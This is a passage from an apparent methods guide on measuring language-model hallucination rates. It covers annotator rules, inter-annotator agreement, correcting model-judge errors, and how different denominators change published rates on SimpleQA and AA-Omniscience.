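The faithfulness rule is right for tasks such as summarising a report or answering only from a company's documents, where adding something from elsewhere is a fault even if it is true. A test of general knowledge needs the factual rule, and its annotators need permission to look beyond the reference answer.

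Annotators also need a label for claims they find no evidence for or against. The instructions for *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allow the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". A claim is refuted only if a statement in the evidence is incompatible with it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. According to the paper, a judge without this rule mistakes missing evidence for contradiction and inflates the rate of false claims. The VeriTrail instructions make the same distinction and have annotators consider whether they would be comfortable saying that, based on the articles, the claim is not true.

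Without such a rule, the annotators might have marked the 12 undecided answers in the 200-answer example as incorrect because they found no evidence for them. That would have raised the number of incorrect answers from 50 to 62 and the hallucination rate from 25% to 31%, even though nobody had shown that any of the 12 was false.

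## Collecting the labels and checking their reliability

Two careful annotators following the same rules will still label some answers differently. Researchers need to know how often, because a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little if two annotators' labels would give rates that far apart for the same model.

### From choosing annotators to settling disagreements

Annotators need to know enough about the subject to judge the answers. Almost anyone can compare a name with a reference answer, but checking a claim about tenancy law takes legal training. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether three models hallucinated more about the law in some cities than in others. They gave each model 100 everyday legal problems, repeated each problem for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked the model to name and summarise a relevant law.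 Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the laws and compared them with the 900 summaries.

Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since someone who expects a model to do well may give it the benefit of the doubt. Testers can remove the model names and shuffle the answers. They should also give each annotator a similar mix of answers. If one person labels all of model X's answers and a stricter colleague labels all of model Y's, model Y will look worse than it is. Curran and colleagues avoided this by giving each lawyer an equal share of every model, city and area of law.

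The instructions should say which sources annotators may consult and how long they may spend on each answer. Both affect the number of undecided answers, because annotators with less time or fewer sources will give up more often. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators use AI fact-checking tools as well as web searches, but not as the only basis for a label. This limit is sensible because a human label copied from a model can't serve as an independent check on models. It is unclear how much the labels depend on outside sources, because the researchers didn't record how often annotators consulted them, which they could have done by adding a column for the source.

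If a trial batch leads the testers to change the rules, the annotators should label that batch again so that the final counts include no labels made under the old rules. Written examples also help, and Curran and colleagues put some in their guide before labelling began.

Labelling every answer twice is expensive, so many researchers double-label only a share of them. Both lawyers labelled 216 of the 900 legal summaries (24%), chosen to cover every model, city and area of law. The two annotators have to work independently, and the testers should calculate their agreement before anyone discusses the differences. Afterwards the annotators can talk through their disagreements, or a third person can decide. The original labels are worth keeping because they are the only record of how hard the answers were to judge.

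### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, A and B, both label 100 of the 200 answers in the running example:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | B: unsure | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 55 | 4 | 3 | 62 |
| A: incorrect | 3 | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| A: unsure | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| B's total | 60 | 27 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 20 + 7 = 82 answers, so their observed agreement is 82%. But they would agree on some answers even if they labelled at random. A labels 62% of answers correct and B labels 60% correct, so by chance alone both would choose "correct" for 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2% of them. Doing the same for the other two labels and adding up gives the chance agreement:

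0.62 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.27 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 45.8%.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.458)/(1 − 0.458) = 0.67.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two lawyers in *Place Matters* reached 0.66. By a common rule of thumb, anything over 0.60 is "substantial" agreement, but that is little help in judging how far off a particular rate might be.

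Kappa combines all the labels. In the table, at least one annotator chose "correct" for 67 answers, and the annotators agreed on 55 (82%). At least one chose "unsure" for 18 answers, and the annotators agreed on only 7 (39%), so the missing rate is much less reliable than a kappa of 0.67 suggests.

Kappa also doesn't show whether one annotator uses "unsure" more freely. Suppose A and B agree on the same 82 answers, but B labels the other 18 unsure, while A labels 10 of them correct and 8 incorrect. Kappa is then 0.68, slightly higher than before. But A's labels give a missing rate of 7% and a hallucination rate of 28%, while B's give 25% and 20%. The difference is obvious from the two annotators' totals, which is a good reason to publish the whole table.

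When nearly all answers get the same label, kappa can be low despite high agreement. Suppose two annotators label 100 answers. Both label 90 correct and 2 incorrect, and they disagree on the other 8, with each annotator labelling four of those incorrect. They agree on 92% of answers, but chance agreement is 88.7%, so kappa is only 0.29. The low value is informative here because the annotators agree on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them labels incorrect. A hallucination rate calculated from these labels would be unreliable.

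Two annotators can have a kappa of 1 and still both be wrong, for example because they relied on the same outdated web page.

### People and seven model judges on the same answers

Valjakka and colleagues measured how well people agreed with each other and how well model judges agreed with people. Their 300 questions came in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One annotator labelled all 900 answers from three models, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 271 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.81.

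The researchers didn't settle the 29 disagreements. They used the main annotator's labels throughout, so any leaning that annotator had towards one label affects all the human rates. By these labels, 44.6% of the answers were hallucinated.

Seven model judges then labelled the same 900 answers with three different prompts. One used the faithfulness rule and another the factual rule. The last was a longer version of the factual prompt with instructions for special cases. The paper reports each judge's errors separately for the three answering models, and adding them up gives these hallucination rates:

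| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual prompt | Longer factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2% | 43.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.1% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.9% | 35.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6% | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| *Human annotator (factual rule)* | | *44.6%* | |

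The measured hallucination rate for one fixed set of answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the judge and the prompt. Every judge reported fewer hallucinations with the factual prompt, and five of the seven came within about three points of the human rate. Llama-3-8B reported far too few hallucinations, missing 260 of the 401. All seven judges had passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true extra detail, so a judge that passes such a check may still fail on real answers.

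The factual prompt was also more detailed than the faithfulness prompt, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each rule. Its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.41 under the faithfulness rule to 0.71 under the factual rule with the short versions, and from 0.31 to 0.74 with the structured versions. The rule mattered much more than the level of detail.

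Long answers were harder to judge. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers but 18–19% of the longest complete ones. A judge checked only on short answers may be much less reliable on long ones.

A judge can also closely match the human hallucination rate while mislabeling many answers. With the factual prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a rate of 44.1%, almost the same as the human rate, but it disagreed with the annotator on 112 answers. It flagged 54 acceptable answers and missed 58 hallucinations, so the errors nearly cancelled out. On a set with far fewer hallucinations, they wouldn't cancel, because there would be fewer hallucinations to miss and more acceptable answers to flag by mistake.

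### Faulty reference answers

An annotator who follows the rules perfectly will still produce wrong labels if the reference answers are wrong. High agreement between annotators doesn't reveal this problem, since they all use the same reference answers.

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had one person write each question and its answer, and another answer it independently. They kept only questions on which the two answers matched. As a further check, a third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and a model judge marked 56 of those answers (5.6%) incorrect. The researchers then read all 56:

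- 15 were right, and the judge had made a mistake.
- 7 were incomplete, such as a year when the question asked for a month and year.
- 6 contradicted the source that the person had cited.
- 28 revealed a real fault in the question or its reference answer.

Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Reputable sources disagreed on the answers to others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Some had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The true share of faulty questions could be higher, because the check can't find an error that all three people made.

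Haas and colleagues later found many more problems in a part of SimpleQA. While building SimpleQA Verified, they compared sources for 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers. They also corrected some reference answers. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and accepting a range for numerical answers raised it to 58.4%. The 12% can't be applied to all of SimpleQA, because the researchers had favoured questions that three models got wrong. A wrong reference answer makes a question look hard, so they probably selected faulty questions along with difficult ones.

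Faulty reference answers matter most when comparing the most accurate models. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact will score about 97%, with a measured hallucination rate of about 3%. This makes little difference to a model with a measured rate of 40%, but if the rate is 4%, most of the supposed hallucinations could be correct answers, and ranking that model against one with a rate of 3% would be pointless. A score well above 97% would be suspicious, because the model may have memorised the faulty reference answers.

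A model that answers almost every question correctly has few answers labelled incorrect to recheck, such as 40 out of 1,000 at a rate of 4%. But rechecking only these answers can lower the measured hallucination rate but can't raise it, so people should also recheck a sample of the answers labelled correct.

### Correcting a rate for label errors

If testers know how often an annotator or judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the rate. For a hallucination rate, sensitivity is the share of truly incorrect answers that get the label "incorrect". Specificity is the share of all other answers that don't get it. The observed rate includes the incorrect answers that the annotator catches and the other answers that the annotator labels incorrect by mistake:

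observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way for model judges.

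In the 200-answer example, the observed hallucination rate is 25%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is

(0.25 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20/0.85 = 23.5%.

The annotator labelled 50 of the 200 answers as incorrect, but about 47 were actually incorrect. The annotator caught about 42 of those 47 and wrongly labelled about 8 of the other 153 as incorrect.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but they don't for a model that rarely hallucinates. If the true rate were 5%, the same annotator would report 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.3%, almost twice the true rate. With these error rates, the observed figure is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above. In the SimpleQA check, for example, the judge wrongly marked fewer than 2% of the third person's correct answers as incorrect, but this raised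 the measured error rate from 4.1% to 5.6%.

The formula treats "incorrect" as one category and everything else as the other. Testers who want to correct all three rates together would need the version for more than two labels, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also describe in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

### Using a small human sample to correct a model judge

A model judge can label thousands of answers cheaply, and people can label a few hundred of them to find its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a judge labels 5,000 answers and marks 32% incorrect. People then label 200 of these, chosen at random, and find 50 incorrect. The judge had marked 45 of those 50 incorrect, so its sensitivity is 90%. It had also marked 15 of the other 150 incorrect, so its specificity is 90% as well. The corrected hallucination rate is

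(0.32 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 27.5%.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result. People found 25% of the sample incorrect. The judge marked 30% of the sample and 32% of the full run incorrect, so the full run seems about two points worse than the sample. Adding those two points to 25% gives an estimate of 27%. A refined version, PPI++, gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor and relies on the human labels alone when the judge is useless.

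Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human sample has a different share of correct answers from the full run, for instance because people labelled an older batch. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

If people are already labelling 200 answers, the testers could publish the hallucination rate from those 200. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help. Even at 90%, the correction helps only if the model's accuracy is between 17% and 83%. These limits assume an unlimited supply of answers for the judge to label.

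They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was good enough, so the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. On an easier test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A judge may therefore be worth correcting on one task but not on another.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. When J is close to 0, a small error in any of the inputs becomes a large error in the result.

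The correction can also fail when testers estimate a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. This saves labelling, but judges are often less accurate on some models' answers than on others'. With the factual prompt in the test by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's specificity was 91% on Gemma-2-9B's answers but only 73% on Mistral-7B's. GPT-5.4 put Mistral-7B's hallucination rate at 58.7%. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity and specificity measured on Gemma-2-9B's answers raises it to 65.5%, further from the human annotator's 51.0%.

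Comparisons between models can come out backwards. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points |
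| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3, so it could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models with shared error rates gave a much worse result than no correction, and that result looked statistically convincing. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the plausible range, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. With PPI++, the right model came out ahead, but its estimated lead was about three times too large.

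Low values of J, or values that differ widely between models, are therefore a warning, but similar values don't guarantee a good correction. On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5, a difference that could have been due to chance. The models were practically tied, but correcting both with the same error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points. PPI++ put it behind by 0.9 points.

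Fiedler recommends that testers state whether they corrected their rates and, if so, by which method and with how many human labels. They should also publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and measure them separately for each model before comparing the two. If J is low for either model, it is better to make a weaker claim than to pick the method that gives the most favourable result.

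## Choosing the denominator of the hallucination rate

Reliable labels fix the number of incorrect answers, but testers still have to decide what to divide it by. Suppose that all 30 unsure labels in the 200-answer example mark declined answers. The model then answered 120 questions correctly, answered 50 incorrectly and declined 30. Three formulas in current use give very different rates:

| Formula | Question it answers | Example |
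|---|---|---|
| I/N | How often does someone who asks a question get a wrong answer? | 50/200 = 25.0% |
| I/(C+I) | When the model gives an answer, how often is it wrong? | 50/170 = 29.4% |
| I/(I+U) | When the model doesn't answer correctly, how often does it give a wrong answer instead of declining? | 50/80 = 62.5% |

Publications use different denominators for the "hallucination rate", so rates of 25% and 62.5% may describe the same answers from the same model.

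I/N is the right figure for a company that wants to know how many wrong answers its customers will get. If I/N is 0.25 and customers ask 10,000 similar questions a day, about 2,500 of the replies will be wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs I/(C+I), which excludes the questions the model declined, because the model did answer theirs.

I/(I+U) is meant to separate a model's tendency to guess from its knowledge. Suppose one model knows the answers to 180 of 200 questions, another knows only 20, and both guess wrongly at everything else. Their I/N rates are 10% and 90%, but I/(I+U) is 100% for both because each model always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience (Jackson et al.) uses a version of this formula to estimate how likely a model is to answer incorrectly when it doesn't know the right answer.

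The weakness of I/(I+U) is that labels don't record what a model knows. The formula treats every correct answer as known and every declined question as unknown, which isn't always true. When Zong and colleagues allowed GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know", it declined many questions that it could have answered. Lucky guesses can also make the rate too low. If a model knows none of the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, guesses at 100 and declines 100, it will get about 50 right and 50 wrong. I/(I+U) is then 50/150 = 33%, although the model guessed on half the questions.

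An advantage of I/N for comparing models is that it counts the same questions for every model. With the other two formulas, each model's behaviour determines which questions count. For example, I/(C+I) may cover only the 50 easiest questions for a cautious model but include hard ones for a bolder model. Testers can reduce this problem by also comparing the two models on the questions that both answered.

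### Converting one rate into another

The model answers C + I of the N questions, which is a share of 1 − missing rate. Therefore

I/N = I/(C+I) × (1 − missing rate).

In the example, 29.4% × 85% = 25%. Similarly, the model fails to answer correctly on I + U questions, a share of 1 − accuracy, so

I/N = I/(I+U) × (1 − accuracy),

and 62.5% × 40% = 25%.

Neither multiplier can exceed 1, so I/N is never higher than either of the other rates. I/(I+U) is higher than I/(C+I) when a model makes some mistakes and gives more correct answers than refusals. A publication that uses I/(I+U) will therefore usually report the highest of the three rates for a model that answers many questions correctly.

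A reader who has I/(C+I) and I/(I+U) but not I/N can calculate it directly:

I/N = 1 / [1/(I/(C+I)) + 1/(I/(I+U)) − 1].

In the example, this is 1/(3.4 + 1.6 − 1) = 25%. A single rate is not enough to calculate the other two unless the model made no mistakes or the reader also knows its accuracy or missing rate.

### How one changed answer moves each rate

The formulas also respond differently when a model's behaviour changes. This table starts from the 200-answer example and changes one answer at a time:

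| Change | I/N | I/(C+I) | I/(I+U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 29.4% | 62.5% |
| Declined becomes correct | 25.0% | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| Declined becomes incorrect | 25.5% | 29.8% | 63.8% |
| Correct becomes declined | 25.0% | 29.6% | 61.7% |
| Incorrect becomes declined | 24.5% | 29.0% | 61.3% |
| Incorrect becomes correct | 24.5% | 28.8% | 62.0% |

I/N depends only on the number of wrong answers. If the model guesses at a question it would otherwise have declined, I/N rises when the guess is wrong and stays the same when it is right, so any guess that might be wrong raises I/N on average.

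A guess can raise or lower I/(C+I). If its chance of being right is q, the expected number of wrong answers becomes I + 1 − q, out of C + I + 1 answers. The expected rate falls if

(I + 1 − q)/(C + I + 1) < I/(C + I),

which simplifies to q > C/(C+I). The guess must be more likely to be right than the model's answers have been so far. In the example, the threshold is 120/170, or 70.6%.

Because of this threshold, a model that is right on only 20% of the questions it answers can lower its I/(C+I) with guesses that have a 30% chance of being right. A model that is right on 98% of them would raise its expected rate by giving an answer that is 95% likely to be right, even though most users would want that answer.

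I/(I+U) rises when the model answers a question it previously declined, even if the answer is right. A correct answer removes the question from the denominator, so the rate goes from 50/80 (62.5%) to 50/79 (63.3%). The rate falls if the model declines questions it now answers correctly. If it declined all 120 of them, the rate would drop to 50/200 (25%), but users would still get the same 50 wrong answers.

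Replacing a wrong answer with a refusal also lowers I/(I+U) more than replacing it with the right answer does, as the last two rows of the table show. A developer who wanted only to lower this rate would do better to teach the model to decline than to teach it facts. I/(I+U) is therefore a poor target on its own, although it can still be informative alongside accuracy.

### Zero and very small denominators

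A model that declines every question has C + I = 0, so its I/(C+I) is undefined (0/0). Software that prints 0% in this case would put a model that never answers at the top of a ranking. I/(I+U) is also undefined for a model that answers everything correctly, though printing 0% would do less harm there. It is better to write "undefined" in both cases and give the counts.

Small denominators cause a similar problem. If a model answers only two of 200 questions, its I/(C+I) can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Llama 3 8B came close to this in the test by Zong and colleagues, declining nearly every question once it was allowed to.

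The best models have few wrong or missing answers, so a single answer can change their I/(I+U) sharply. Suppose a model gives 198 correct answers, one wrong answer and one refusal. Its I/(I+U) is 1/2 = 50%. If it then learns to answer the question it declined, the rate doubles to 1/1 = 100%, although the model is now right on 199 of 200 questions. I/N is 0.5% in both cases.

### A reversed ranking on SimpleQA

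Two models can change places when the denominator changes, as they did in the first SimpleQA results from 2024. The models are obsolete, but Wei and colleagues published the shares of correct, incorrect and declined answers for all of them, so a reader can calculate every rate. The last two columns here come from those shares:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Incorrect (I/N) | I/(C+I) | I/(I+U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
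| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 77.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 98.4% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 88.7% | 69.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53.0% | 83.9% |

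Claude 3 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o as a share of all questions (I/N), at 19.6% against 60.8%, but a higher rate as a share of the questions each model answered (I/(C+I)), at 79.4% against 61.4%. The ranking reverses because Haiku declined three quarters of the questions, so it gave few wrong answers in total even though most of its answers were wrong. On 1,000 such questions, Haiku would give about 196 wrong answers and 51 right ones, and GPT-4o would give about 608 wrong and 382 right.

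Haiku attempted a quarter of the questions and answered 20.6% of those correctly. That accuracy looks even worse given that Haiku could decline to answer. If it had been good at declining questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest would have been much higher.

The results for o1-mini and o1-preview show the weakness of I/(I+U). The larger model, o1-preview, answered five times as many questions correctly, and its share of wrong answers was 15 percentage points lower. Yet its I/(I+U) was higher, at 83.9% against 69.0%, because it rarely declined and its additional correct answers made the denominator smaller. It was less likely to decline when it couldn't answer correctly, but using the rate as a general measure of reliability would favor o1-mini, the worse model.

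All these rates are high partly because the question writers checked four OpenAI model answers to each question and kept only questions with at least one wrong answer. Most of those answers came from versions of GPT-4, so the selection may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage against Claude.

The published table gives GPT-4o's accuracy among attempted questions as 38.0%, which can't be right because it is lower than the model's accuracy among all questions, 38.2%. Leaving out declined questions shrinks the denominator without removing any correct answers, so accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Dividing the published share of correct answers by the share of questions attempted gives 38.2/99.0 = 38.6%. The same check works on any table that includes both accuracy figures.

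### The formula behind AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience asks models short factual questions on 42 topics. According to Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions from authoritative sources. The models have to answer from memory, without search or other tools. A model judge then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grades work like this:

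- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- A reply that the model isn't certain of the value is not attempted.

If P is the number of partially correct answers, then N = C + P + I + U, and the published hallucination rate is

I/(I + P + U).

A partially correct answer lowers this rate just as a refusal does, because it adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. The denominator is still every response that isn't correct, so multiplying the published rate by 1 − accuracy still gives I/N. However, the multiplier for converting I/(C+I) to I/N becomes 1 − missing rate − P/N, because partially correct answers count in neither C nor I.

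Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025. The last two columns of this table follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates they reported:

| Model | Accuracy | Published rate | I/N | I/(C+I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

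Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, so their published rates have the same denominator, and GPT-5's higher rate means that it gave more wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku's published rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but among answers that were either right or wrong, the two models had about the same share wrong.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems with search tools, since a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can look it up. A low I/(I+P+U) is useful in such systems, but they would still need to handle the wrong answers that Haiku gives without searching.

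#### Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

A more recent comparison shows how much the choice of denominator can exaggerate a change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Its accuracy had also risen, and the conversions give the other rates:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
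| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Published rate, I/(I+P+U) | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| I/N | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| I/(C+I) | 25.2% | 26.2% |

The published rate rose by nine points, but wrong answers rose by only 1.8 points as a share of all questions. The higher accuracy would have raised the published rate to 67.1% even if the number of wrong answers had stayed the same. Fable 5.1 did guess more, but a user would notice a much smaller difference than nine points.

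The September figures also show that the treatment of partially correct answers can change the rate by six or seven points, even when only about one answer in 40 gets that grade. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right and 23.8% wrong, which leaves about 2.4% partially correct and 6.6% declined. Artificial Analysis described the 72.6% as the share of questions the model attempted among those it didn't get correct. Taken literally, that puts partially correct answers in the numerator and gives (23.8 + 2.4)/32.8 = 79.9%. The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues mentions only incorrect answers and refusals, and leaving out partially correct answers gives 23.8/30.4 = 78.3%. Only the formula in the paper gives 72.6%.

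Fable 5's own rate has also changed. When the model came out in June, The Decoder, a technology news site, gave its rate as 55% and its AA-Omniscience score as 40. That score is now called the net score and equals accuracy minus I/N, in percentage points. Since I/N = rate × (1 − accuracy), the two figures can be solved for accuracy:

accuracy = (net score + rate)/(1 + rate) = (0.40 + 0.55)/1.55 = 61%.

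This puts I/N at about 21%, close to the 22.0% in September, although the published rate was almost nine points lower. The reason the results changed is unclear, but different test settings could explain it.

#### Results in November 2026

The November results come from v1.1, the newer version of the test, which uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), net scores fell by two points on average with the new questions.

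In November, before Artificial Analysis added Claude Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the v1.1 leaderboard, at 68%. Its net score was 46, which implies that 68 − 46 = 22% of its answers were wrong. The published formula therefore gives a hallucination rate of about 22/(100 − 68) = 69%. Because both inputs are rounded, the true rate could be between 65% and 73%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving for accuracy as before gives about 59%. The two models compare as follows:

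| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 59% |
| Declined or partially correct | 10% | 37% |
| I/N | 22% | 5% |
| I/(C+I) | 24% | 7% |
| I/(I+P+U) | 69% | 11% |

Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1 by all three formulas, but the size of the gap varies. Fable 5.1's rate is about five times as high by I/N, more than three times as high by I/(C+I) and six times as high by the published formula. Gemini 4 Carbon also gave about nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions, which none of the three rates shows directly.

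Readers who make such calculations need figures from the same model, settings and version of the test. The leaderboard's summary gives a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 at the "max" effort setting but an accuracy of 66% at "xhigh", so subtracting one from the other would mix two sets of answers.

The lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A rate of 1% means the model declined or partially answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. This rate, like Flan-T5's low rate in Head-to-Tail, is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy.

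Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5.1 in accuracy. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). We can't tell from their accuracy ranking which gives fewer wrong answers.

### Names that conflict

Applied to the 200-answer example, with no partially correct answers, some published measures give these results:

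| Published name | Formula | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | I/N | 25.0% | Head-to-Tail |
| Hallucination rate | I/(C+I) | 29.4% | FactNet |
| Hallucination rate | I/(I+P+U) | 62.5% | Jackson and colleagues |
| Non-hallucination rate | 1 − I/(I+P+U) | 37.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| Correct given attempted | C/(C+I) | 70.6% | Wei and colleagues |
| Miss rate | (I+U)/N | 40.0% | *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* |
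| Missing rate | U/N | 15.0% | Head-to-Tail |

"Non-hallucination rate" is especially easy to misread. The 37.5% covers only the 80 questions that the model didn't answer correctly, but a reader could take it for the share of all responses that were free of hallucinations, which is 75%.

A miss rate also needs care because it combines wrong answers with refusals. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* reports miss rates of 94.5% for GPT-3.5 and 63.7% for GPT-4 when the models were asked, at the lowest temperature setting, who had founded various start-ups. GPT-3.5 always gave a name, so its missing rate was zero and all of its misses were hallucinations. GPT-4 declined more often than it hallucinated, so fewer than 32% of its responses were hallucinations. The models therefore differed much more in their rates of wrong answers than in their miss rates.

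### Publishing the counts

Testers should publish C, I, U and N with every hallucination rate, along with any further category such as partially correct answers. They should also write out the formula, because different formulas share the name. A full statement for the example would be: "Of 200 questions, the model answered 120 correctly, answered 50 incorrectly and declined 30. The hallucination rate (incorrect answers divided by all questions) was 25%."

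Counts are better than rounded percentages, particularly for accurate models. If a publication gives accuracy as 99% and wrong answers as 1%, I/(I+U) could be anything from about 33% to 100% because of rounding. With the counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need and see how many answers it depends on.

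## Reporting undecided answers and sampling error

Two kinds of uncertainty remain after testers choose a formula. Annotators may have left some answers undecided, and a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Testers should report these separately because each needs a different remedy. More checking reduces the number of undecided answers, and more questions reduce sampling error.

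Statisticians treat an undecided answer as missing data: it may well be right or wrong, but nobody has recorded which. (This has nothing to do with the model declining to answer.)

### The Wandbot evaluation

Wandbot is Weights & Biases' support assistant for software developers. It searches the company's documentation and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. To measure Wandbot's accuracy, the company took 132 questions from real users and had its own machine learning engineers label the answers. Each answer had only one labeller. Five engineers labelled 20 answers each, and the author of the write-up labelled the other 32.

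The engineers ran any code in an answer to see whether it worked, and they could discuss difficult cases on a shared call. The guidelines called for as few "unsure" labels as possible, "ideally zero unsures", and a written reason for each one.

The engineers labelled 88 answers correct, 32 incorrect and 12 unsure. The incorrect answers included made-up code and replies in Japanese to questions in English. The engineers mostly chose unsure when a question was so vague or confusing that they couldn't tell whether the answer met the user's need, or when an answer seemed right but was too general. For example, a user might ask how to use one of the company's tools with another firm's software and get an explanation of the tool alone.

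In these cases the engineers mainly doubted whether the answer was good enough, not whether its facts were true. Asking the users what they meant would have helped more than searching for more evidence.

Weights & Biases counted the unsure answers as incorrect and reported an accuracy of 88/132 = 66.7%. It also noted that leaving them out gives 88/120 = 73.3%, almost seven points higher.

### Four ways to treat undecided answers

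| Treatment | Wandbot's accuracy | Wandbot's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Drop them | 73.3% | 26.7% |
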